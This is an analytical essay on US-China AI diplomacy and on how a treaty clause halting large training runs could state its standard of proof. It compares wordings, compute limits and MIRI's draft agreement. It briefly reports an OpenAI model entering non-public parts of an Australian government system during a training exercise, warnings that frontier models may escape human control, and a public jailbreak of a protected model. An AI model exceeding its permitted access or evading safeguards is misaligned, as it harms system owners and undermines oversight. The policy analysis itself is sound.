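The channel is the closest thing the two states have to a trigger clause, since certain events are supposed to set off a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the governments had still not published a threshold, named the channel's staff or said what should happen after an alert. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent later spoke of any "serious" incident involving a country's own models.

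A real case shows how much those words leave open. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. An American official could reasonably call this serious because the model entered a government system without permission, or minor because it did no known damage and had nothing to do with China. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

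The channel can probably work even though the two states left "incident" undefined. A needless warning leads only to a phone call and some embarrassment, so a government can send one on thin evidence, and the receiving government doesn't have to do anything in return. Under the halting rule, the loss from a false alarm is so small that the threshold for sending a warning is close to zero. The loss from needlessly stopping every large training run would be much larger. The missing definition is therefore weak evidence that the two states would sign a halt clause with an undefined standard of proof, and even weaker evidence that such a clause would work.

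### Did the November dialogue take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. When a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry for a date on 8 October, the ministry told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

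It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue followed. The official Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks. Bessent went on television the next day and described the leaders' exchange. Neither account mentions a separate session. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or the session may have been delayed.

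Bessent did announce that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first rule covers every military decision, while the second leaves room for small autonomous actions, such as a drone picking its own target in a skirmish. Xinhua's account contains no military pledge, only Xi's general remark that AI should remain under human control. A week later neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

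The earlier pledge on this subject was narrower and clearer. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that each government wanted this policy for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. Vague wording does little damage to a pledge like this, because both sides would keep it anyway.

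### What each government says about binding limits

Trump's position on AI guardrails has shifted, but he has not moved towards a binding agreement. In May he told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". In September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

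The last two remarks are compatible because "guardrails" is vague. It can mean laws or the voluntary company safeguards that Bessent praised in May. The administration has been much clearer about international control. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

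China's government sounds more favourable to rules. In September, according to Xinhua's Japanese service, its Foreign Ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was ready to keep talking to Washington. In November, after the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, the ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At home, China already requires developers to register models and have them tested, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls its AI regulations the most extensive in the world.

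Official Chinese writing also expresses more concern than before. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). The essay is good evidence that the party leadership tolerates serious discussion of the danger. But it is not an offer to stop training, since a government can fear a technology and still want to have it first.

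### Which part of a halt would they resist?

Leaving out the standard of proof helps only if the standard is what keeps a government from signing. Neither the United States nor China has published a position on a halt clause, so the table below combines their 2026 statements with their conduct in older negotiations.

| Part of a halt | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding obligation | Opposes "robust regulation" | Favours international rules in general, but its statements on the dialogue contain no offer to limit training |
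| Inspection | No clear position on AI; in 2001 it rejected inspections for biological weapons, partly to protect secrets | No clear position on AI; in 1996 it wanted test ban inspections to need a large majority |
| Outside judgement | Rejects "global governance" | Wants a central role for the UN, with rules based on "broad consensus" |
| Standard of proof | Not raised | Not raised |

The United States objects to the obligation and to outside judgement. China's objections are less clear. It may resist outside judgement nearly as much as the United States does, while describing its position in friendlier terms. Its support for the UN does not necessarily mean it would accept an outside verdict, because a rule that needs broad consensus is hard to use against a major power, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

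On this evidence, neither the United States nor China has objected to a stated standard of proof, so leaving it out would not remove a known obstacle to signing. They could still object once drafting began, because disputes over proof tend to come late, after the parties have accepted the main obligation. China, for example, objected to the voting rule for test ban inspections near the end of the talks. The negotiators resolved that objection by requiring more votes, not by leaving the voting rule blank.

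Leaving the standard unstated could also win signatures indirectly. A government that rejects a binding halt might sign one if it could always deny that the halt had begun. The missing standard would weaken the obligation without anyone having to admit it. I expect this would be the main attraction for a reluctant government. It is uncomfortable for supporters of a halt, because the feature that wins the signature also prevents enforcement.

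### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Three recent texts offer evidence on whether vague wording persuades governments to sign. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, endorsed the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a non-binding call for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain declined to sign, even though the wording was vague. Britain objected partly to the vagueness, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

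More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives, and Kratsios said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American signature therefore didn't reflect a change of mind about binding limits. Vagueness also can't explain why the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, since both texts were general and non-binding. The host, the topics and the political circumstances had all changed between the two summits.

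Negotiators in Geneva got further by leaving open the harder question of whether their text will be legally binding. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, and experts have two years to write a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

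This is the best AI example of silence producing agreement, and it worked because the text was silent on the point in dispute. As with Resolution 242, the agreed text started a process, and nobody had to act on the missing part right away. The experts will still have to address legal force, probably in 2028. A halt clause can't postpone its hardest question this way, because the question arises as soon as a test produces a worrying result.

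### Signature against enforcement

The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let *s* be the probability that both states sign, and *e* the probability that, once they have signed, both actually halt when the evidence calls for it. The chance of getting a halt that works is then *s* × *e*. (To compare two texts fairly, "when the evidence calls for it" has to mean the same thing for both, for instance when danger is more likely than not.)

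Silence is the better choice when:

*s*(silent) × *e*(silent) > *s*(stated) × *e*(stated)

Dividing both sides by *s*(stated) × *e*(silent) gives:

*s*(silent) / *s*(stated) > *e*(stated) / *e*(silent)

In words, silence has to raise the chance of signature by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of enforcement. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Standard stated | Standard unstated |
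|---|---|---|
| Chance that both sign | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that both halt when they should | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of a halt that works | 12% | 6% |

Leaving the standard unstated doubles the chance of signature from 20 to 40 per cent, but cuts the chance of enforcement from 60 to 15 per cent, so the chance of a working halt falls from 12 to 6 per cent. To get back to 12 per cent, a text without the standard would need either an 80 per cent chance of signature (0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12) or a 30 per cent chance of enforcement (0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12).

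If a treaty that states its standard has a 50 per cent chance of being signed, leaving the standard unstated can at most double that chance, and does more harm than good if it cuts enforcement by more than half. If the chance is only 5 per cent, leaving the standard unstated could in principle multiply it by 20. The case for an unstated standard is therefore strongest when a treaty that states one has almost no chance of being signed.

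Nobody has good estimates of how much leaving the standard unstated would raise the chance of signing an AI halt or lower the chance of enforcing it. The nearest statistical evidence is that environmental treaties with numerical targets have about 30 per cent fewer ratifications. If that carried over to a halt, which is doubtful, leaving the standard unstated would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of enforcement by less than 30 per cent. The record of undefined terms in arms control suggests a larger reduction when one party badly wants to continue and no outsider can rule on the dispute.

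The two probabilities are also linked. Governments that would sign either text are probably fairly willing to halt. Leaving the standard unstated adds signatures from governments that would refuse a clear one, and those governments are the most likely to argue that the evidence is too weak. An estimate of *e* based on willing governments would be too high for them.

### Useful channels and false security

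The comparison gives a treaty no value unless it produces a halt, which is too harsh. Even an unenforceable agreement might lead to regular meetings, shared testing methods or a list of large computing centres. It might also do harm if governments rely on a halt that never comes and neglect their own defences.

Both effects fit into the same framework. Suppose a dangerous model does appear. A halt that works is worth 100 units, the treaty brings *B* units of other benefits in any case, and a halt that fails costs an extra *H* units because governments had counted on it. The expected value of a text is:

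*s* × (100*e* + *B* − (1 − *e*) × *H*)

With the probabilities from the example and no false security (*H* = 0), the stated text is worth 0.2 × (60 + *B*) and the silent one 0.4 × (15 + *B*). These are equal when *B* is 30, and above that the silent text is better because it is twice as likely to bring the side benefits. If false security does 20 units of harm, the break-even point rises to 56, since the silent text fails far more often. A supporter of the silent text would then have to believe that the meetings and exchanges were worth more than half as much as the halt.

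The agreements of 2026 make that harder to believe. The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel without any halt commitment, so a treaty should be credited only with benefits they couldn't get separately. An inventory of computing centres might be one of these, but a hotline is not.

It is harder to judge whether the treaty would create a false sense of security. Officials who negotiated a blank standard would know it was blank, and intelligence agencies would keep watching the other side. But legislators and the public might not notice, and a government that wanted to avoid further concessions could cite the treaty as proof that it had dealt with the problem.

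Governments can try again after a failed negotiation, but the comparison treats the failure as final. A halt clause that leaves the standard unstated might also be improved later. The undefined encryption rule in SALT II at least kept the issue open until START settled it twelve years later. But twelve years is a very long time in AI, and a state that benefits from the missing standard has little reason to help define it.

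### Parallel steps or binding limits?

Some specialists think the United States and China should not negotiate limits for now. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information that helps both. For example, he thinks a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

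Sheehan accepts that American officials can't take Chinese assurances at face value, but thinks detailed conversations reveal whether the other side has seriously studied a risk. Without such conversations, leaders in each country will assume the other is ignoring safety, and race harder. He also opposes trading safety measures for looser chip export controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make anyone's models safer.

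MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the parties "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". They would limit the talks to a short list of technical risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and postpone red lines until the two sides have built some confidence. They are responding to more ambitious proposals from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, and Paul Triolo, an industry analyst. McGuire wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with defined red lines for matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

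The modest approach fits what the two governments have been willing to do, and its supporters are probably right that demanding binding limits in 2026 would have ended the discussions. But it covers only steps that each country would take alone. A government loses nothing by keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, even if its rival does not, but one that stops its largest training runs may lose its lead, so it will want a promise in return and a way to verify it. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel steps may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

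Both positions count against leaving the standard of proof unstated. If binding limits are out of reach, omitting the standard won't bring them closer, because the governments object to being bound and to being judged. If a shock such as a major AI accident made both willing to accept a binding halt, they would already have conceded the hardest points, and agreeing on how much evidence to require would be a smaller step. Leaving the standard unstated helps mainly when both governments want a halt in principle and the standard is the last unresolved issue. The test ban negotiations showed that this can happen, but nothing in the public statements of the United States and China suggests that they are close to it.

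Parallel work could make a stated standard easier to agree on later. If American and Chinese testers had compared methods for several years, they would be more likely to draw similar conclusions from the same result, and each government would have a better idea of what it was promising. But explaining how to test for a dangerous capability can help the other side build it. Sheehan suggests that officials could discuss their general approach to testing where the technical details are too risky to share.

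## Which wordings lie between silence and a fixed standard?

Drafters have several options between leaving the standard of proof blank and setting a percentage. They can require more proof for a long halt than for a short one, name a body to set the standard later, or replace the capability with something easier to measure. Published proposals for AI agreements already use several of these options.

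### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Their main rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

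| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10^23 operations covers further training of existing models. These limits are low compared with the about 3 × 10^24 operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025.

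Under a computing limit, inspectors don't have to establish what a model can do, which is the hardest thing to prove. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's working speed and the length of the run. For example, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

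The draft also removes the need to argue about motive, because it states that unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The Biological Weapons Convention has no such presumption, so its members have had to argue about the purpose of each other's laboratories.

But vague standards of proof reappear in other parts of the draft:

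| Consequence | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an approved run | Monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | The coalition's technical body |
| Switching off chips | Monitors lack "sufficient assurance" that the use is permitted | The technical body |
| Inspecting a suspected site | "Credible information" | The United States and China together |
| Sabotage or military attack | "Credible evidence" | The state that wants to act |

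Unlike the Rome Statute's standards, the draft's don't clearly rise with the severity of the consequence. An attack needs only "credible evidence", and the attacking state judges whether it has any. The attack must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the coalition's Executive Council reviews it afterwards. But the Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. In a dispute between them, this would repeat the main weakness of the Iraq resolution.

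The voting rules also make it easier to prevent a run than to pause one. A run above 10^22 needs approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country can prevent it. Once the run is under way, the technical body can order a pause, but each Council member can veto its decisions. If one government came to regret its approval, the other could therefore veto a pause.

### What a computing limit misses

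Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations would become cheaper as follows:

| Years from now | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
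| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

A few months into the fifth year, the number of operations needed to train such a model would drop below 10^22, and developers could train one without anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, as much as nearly two years of average progress.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers new training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. Somebody has to decide what counts as significant or dramatic, often before anyone has tried the method on a large model. Because of the computing limit, part of what must be proved now concerns research papers rather than models.

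A compute limit also stops safe models along with dangerous ones, which gives up one of the main attractions of Karnofsky's if-then commitments. Choosing the number also requires judging how much risk to accept. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found that the thresholds for starting regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

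### "Convinced" or "determine"

Scholefield and colleagues published their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. They use a computing threshold only as a filter. Government bodies known as AI safety institutes would test the models above it, and two consecutive sentences describe what the institutes must find:

- The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk".
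- If they "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", governments must ensure that its development pauses.

These sentences place the burden of proof on different sides. Suppose the institutes think a model has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier worked example. They are not convinced that it is safe, but they have not determined that it is dangerous. A cautious government would cite the first sentence and demand a pause, while a reluctant one would cite the second and keep training. The proposal is a set of recommendations, not finished treaty text, and a drafter could remove the ambiguity by requiring a pause until the institutes are convinced that the model is safe.

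The proposal also leaves open which institute decides. Testers need deep access to a model to assess its most serious risks, and governments may give that access only to their own institute. The others would then have to trust its results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expects that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would persuade them and the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. They concede that the ideal evidence would be an explanation of how a system reaches its conclusions, which developers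 can't yet give. The British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If developers had to meet a strict standard today, the treaty would probably stop every model above the threshold.

The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level. The American nuclear regulator's goal, for example, is to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. A similar figure in an AI treaty would look precise, but governments would still have to agree on how to calculate it.

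### Amodei's proposals for American law

Dario Amodei's proposals concern domestic law, so they don't require persuading a rival state. He calls them an "early outline" with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Developers and outside evaluators would produce most of the evidence, and the government could block risky training.

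Some of this extends Anthropic's earlier position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

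The November essay also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If the wait were compulsory, regulators would only have to decide whether the model was "much stronger", and wouldn't need proof that it was dangerous. That condition is still vague, but they could replace it with a score on agreed tests.

A vague standard is less risky in a national law than in a treaty because courts and regulators can make it more precise, as they did with the Sherman Act. Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although the White House may resist.

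### Proving that a halt can end

Governments will also need a rule for restarting, and a state may refuse to stop if it can't see how the halt would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies when parties would raise a computing limit, which he calls relaxation conditions. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that was written to end once it achieved its goal.

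Finke grades possible conditions by several criteria. Accuracy means that the condition reflects the real level of risk, and verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. Sovereignty means that each government keeps enough control over its own decisions. Some of his grades are:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
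| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but a date doesn't measure danger. Progress in safety is closer to what governments care about, though it is harder to establish. Finke concludes that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is convincing and applies equally to the condition that starts a halt.

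One of his examples shows how a clear test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had allowed training to resume after 3,000 hours without a complete success, the model would have passed.

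Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, then verifiability. He assumes that the governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The ranking is reasonable for governments with that fear, but verifiability should probably rank higher for the United States and China as they are now, because a state that doubts the danger can use any unclear condition to delay.

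He recommends deferring the question. The computing limit would take effect immediately and last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it, which the parties would have to approve. This improves on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which deferred the restrictions themselves. But if the parties couldn't agree after five years, the limit would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. A state that wanted to resume training could therefore end the limit by rejecting every proposal.

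### A short pause on weak evidence

The remaining wordings are variations on the sample halt clause. In each of them "the Panel" is a joint group of testers, and Annex B still states which training runs must stop. The first variation uses two standards of proof:

> If the Panel has reasonable grounds to believe that a model has a capability named in Annex A, each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B for 30 days, and for longer if the Panel finds that the model more likely than not has the capability.

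A reluctant state might accept this because it would lose much less from a pause than from an open-ended halt. In the worked example, that state would lose 60 units from a needless halt and 40 from a missed danger. If it continues after one positive test, it expects to lose about 19 units (0.47 × 40). If it pauses, runs an independent second test and obeys the result, it would needlessly halt 9 safe models and miss 16 dangerous ones out of 170 that had failed the first test. The average loss is (9 × 60 + 16 × 40) / 170, or about 7 units. Pausing to test is therefore better than continuing if the state loses less than about 12 units from the pause.

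Most of that gain comes from the second test, so the state would rather run the test while training continues. The pause is still useful because it gives the state a reason to let the testers work quickly. That incentive disappears if the pause ends after 30 days regardless, since the state can then refuse access and wait. The drafters could prevent this by not counting days when a party withholds access.

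A rival could also abuse the low standard by demanding one pause after another. Twelve 30-day pauses would stop training for almost a year. A rule against pausing twice for the same model without new evidence would help, as would an annual maximum. Scher and colleagues similarly limit surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country.

This wording can produce a first finding within days. The second finding is less certain, because a quick test may be ambiguous and a laboratory trial may take longer than 30 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a comparable emergency power. The head of its technical body can tighten the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and one refusal is enough to end it.

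### Doubt that stops training

Another wording borrows the IAEA's test and makes doubt a reason to stop:

> Each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B if the Panel cannot verify that a model lacks the capabilities named in Annex A.

It produces an answer quickly because an unfinished investigation leads to a halt. But like the IAEA's test, it doesn't state how much confidence is enough, and the level required makes a large difference. In the worked example, a model that passes one safety test still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous (20 out of 830). If the Panel also requires a clean result on an independent second test, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent (4 out of 733).

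The second test also increases the number of needless halts:

| Out of 1,000 models | One clean test required | Two clean tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Safe models stopped | 90 of 900 | 171 of 900 |

The extra test catches 16 more dangerous models but stops 81 more safe ones. A cautious state might readily accept that trade-off. A reluctant state would probably accept the wording only if it applied to just a few very large runs and came with a list of tests that would be enough to clear a model.

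Without such a list, a rival's testers could keep asking for more access and never declare themselves satisfied, gaining either a longer halt or more commercial secrets. The comparable article in Scher and colleagues' draft is easier to apply because it concerns the use of chips. Inspectors can measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic, or rerun a declared task to see whether it matches. Verifying that a model lacks a particular skill would be much harder.

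### A halt that one state can start

A halt clause could instead copy the snapback procedure from the Iran deal:

> Ten days after a Party notifies the other that it believes a model has a capability named in Annex A, each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B, unless both Parties agree otherwise.

This variation starts a full halt the fastest, and it needs no agreement about evidence. A state that triggers the clause also stops its own companies, which should discourage careless accusations. By contrast, the countries that used snapback to restore sanctions on Iran did not have to impose the same sanctions on themselves.

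A state is less discouraged from making an accusation if a halt would do it little harm. A country with few large training runs could use the clause to freeze a rival's work, and a country about to lose its lead could use it to stay ahead. Secret training would make the clause even more dangerous, because a state could stop its rival and continue alone.

A reluctant state would be giving its main competitor the power to halt its AI industry. It might agree if it feared the competitor's models enough to want the same power in return. A time limit would make the bargain easier to accept, for example if each notification expired after 60 days and the same evidence couldn't support another one.

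### A panel that sets the standard later

If the governments can't agree on a standard during the negotiations, they could give the job to named experts:

> If the Panel finds that a model has a capability named in Annex A, by a standard of proof that it shall adopt within one year, each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B. Until then, reasonable grounds are sufficient.

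A reluctant state can accept an expert council more easily than a strict standard because it has a say in choosing the experts and can argue its case before them. Finke rates the general approach of deferring a decision highly for sovereignty. But he warns that governments may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and may then see its decisions as a loss of control.

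A government could delay by appointing experts who never agree on a standard, which is why the second sentence sets a fallback. If the fallback is stricter than the standard a government hopes to get, that government has a reason to let the panel finish. Without a fallback, the clause requires no more than the silent version until the panel acts. Scholefield and colleagues report similar advice from Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who suggest that broad framework treaties list the later agreements in advance and give each a timetable.

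The panel could also deadlock on individual cases if half its members came from each country and voted with their governments. A chair from a third country could break the tie, but the United States objects to outside judgement, and China might too.

### Tests in an annex

A treaty can also turn the question of proof into a question about scores:

> If a model reaches the score stated in Annex C on any test listed there, each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B. The Parties shall review Annex C every six months, and the existing tests remain in force until the Parties agree on new ones.

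A clause that names a test and a threshold gives a definite result as soon as somebody runs the test. A reluctant state knows exactly what it is accepting and can check its own models before anyone else does. This precision also makes the clause easy to abuse, since developers can train a model to score just below the threshold. A state that liked an outdated test could block its replacement.

Review dates are common in these proposals, but the intervals vary widely. One plan in Scholefield and colleagues' review has governments meet every year to reconsider a computing threshold, while another suggests a revision every couple of months. Scher and colleagues schedule a review conference every three years, though their technical body can propose changes at any time. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, a computing limit left unchanged for three years would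 permit models that would have needed 27 times the limit when it was set (3 × 3 × 3).

Drafters could reduce that problem by making the limit fall automatically. If the number in Annex B dropped by two-thirds each year unless both governments chose to keep it, the decline would roughly match a threefold improvement in algorithms. If the governments disagreed, the limit would tighten instead of becoming obsolete. The rate could still be wrong, and a reluctant state would probably ask for a minimum limit.

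### Broad terms with clear limits

The last variation uses general words to prevent developers from escaping through a technicality:

> If evidence from any source establishes that a model of any design can complete a task listed in Annex A, each Party shall halt all training runs above the limit in Annex B.

Canfil's experiment suggests that lawyers would readily apply general words like "of any design" to a new kind of AI. The phrase would cover military models and future systems that don't resemble today's language models. "From any source" would allow intelligence reports and employee testimony as well as test results.

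A reluctant state could accept this fairly easily, since its rival would face the same broad rule. But broad wording can cover things nobody meant to restrict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. Accepting evidence from any source could also let in forged documents and exaggerated intelligence.

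General wording does little to produce a finding in time. It settles which models and which evidence count, but leaves unclear how convincing the evidence must be, because "establishes" is no more precise on that point than "is found".

### Who benefits from a deadlock?

The variations lead to different results when a model has failed one test and has a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous:

| Wording | After one positive test | If the disagreement continues |
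|---|---|---|
| No stated standard | Training continues | Training continues |
| Short pause, then more proof | Training pauses | Training resumes after 30 days, unless refused access stops the clock |
| Not able to verify | Training halts | The halt continues |
| Notice from one state | Training halts if the cautious state gives notice | The halt continues until any time limit |
| Panel sets the standard later | Training halts under the fallback standard | The fallback remains until the panel replaces it |
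| Tests in an annex | Training halts if the annex lists that test | The existing tests remain |
| General terms | Training continues | Training continues |

The short pause is probably the most promising starting point for the United States and China, because it limits what each side can lose from a false alarm. It would work better combined with other variations. Either state could start the pause by giving notice, the Panel could use tests from an annex, and the pause could last until both sides had allowed those tests to finish. The longer halt would still require a finding that the capability more likely than not existed. Governments would accept this less readily than silence, but a reluctant one could at least calculate the most it could lose from a single accusation.

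### Disciplined ambiguity

A proposal from nuclear arms control offers another middle course. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in early 2026. In *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* (Brookings), Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon argue that fixed limits no longer suit a world with three major nuclear powers. The United States won't let Russia and China each match its arsenal, because they are aligned with each other. Russia and China won't accept a combined total below that of the United States and its nuclear allies.

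Nelson and O'Hanlon propose "disciplined ambiguity". Governments would endorse rough benchmarks that discouraged large increases without prohibiting all growth. They would also exchange data and describe their plans. Monitors would check whether a country's behaviour matched its plans, without trying to verify exact numbers. This is meant to keep uncertainty "bounded and interpretable", so that governments don't prepare for the worst case.

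Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, agrees that numerical limits should not be the focus, but wants a binding US-Russia treaty built on inspections and information exchange. The disagreement with Nelson and O'Hanlon is mainly about legal obligation, since they think binding limits are unrealistic for now and present their framework as a step towards a future agreement.

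Disciplined ambiguity differs from an unstated standard of proof because the parties state what remains uncertain and try to keep it within limits. This could work well for AI declarations. A government might declare that it planned two or three training runs of between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and monitors could check this without learning how the models worked. Rough figures would reveal fewer secrets, which might ease the conflict between verification and spying that Daley describes.

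The approach is less suitable for a halt, because a company must know whether to stop. A range can still help if the treaty specifies how to act on it. Suppose the treaty requires a halt when a model's chance of being dangerous is above 50 per cent, and the Panel estimates that chance at between 40 and 60 per cent. The treaty could require a halt if the whole range is above 50, allow training to continue if the whole range is below 50, and require a 30-day pause and another test if the range crosses 50, as it does here.
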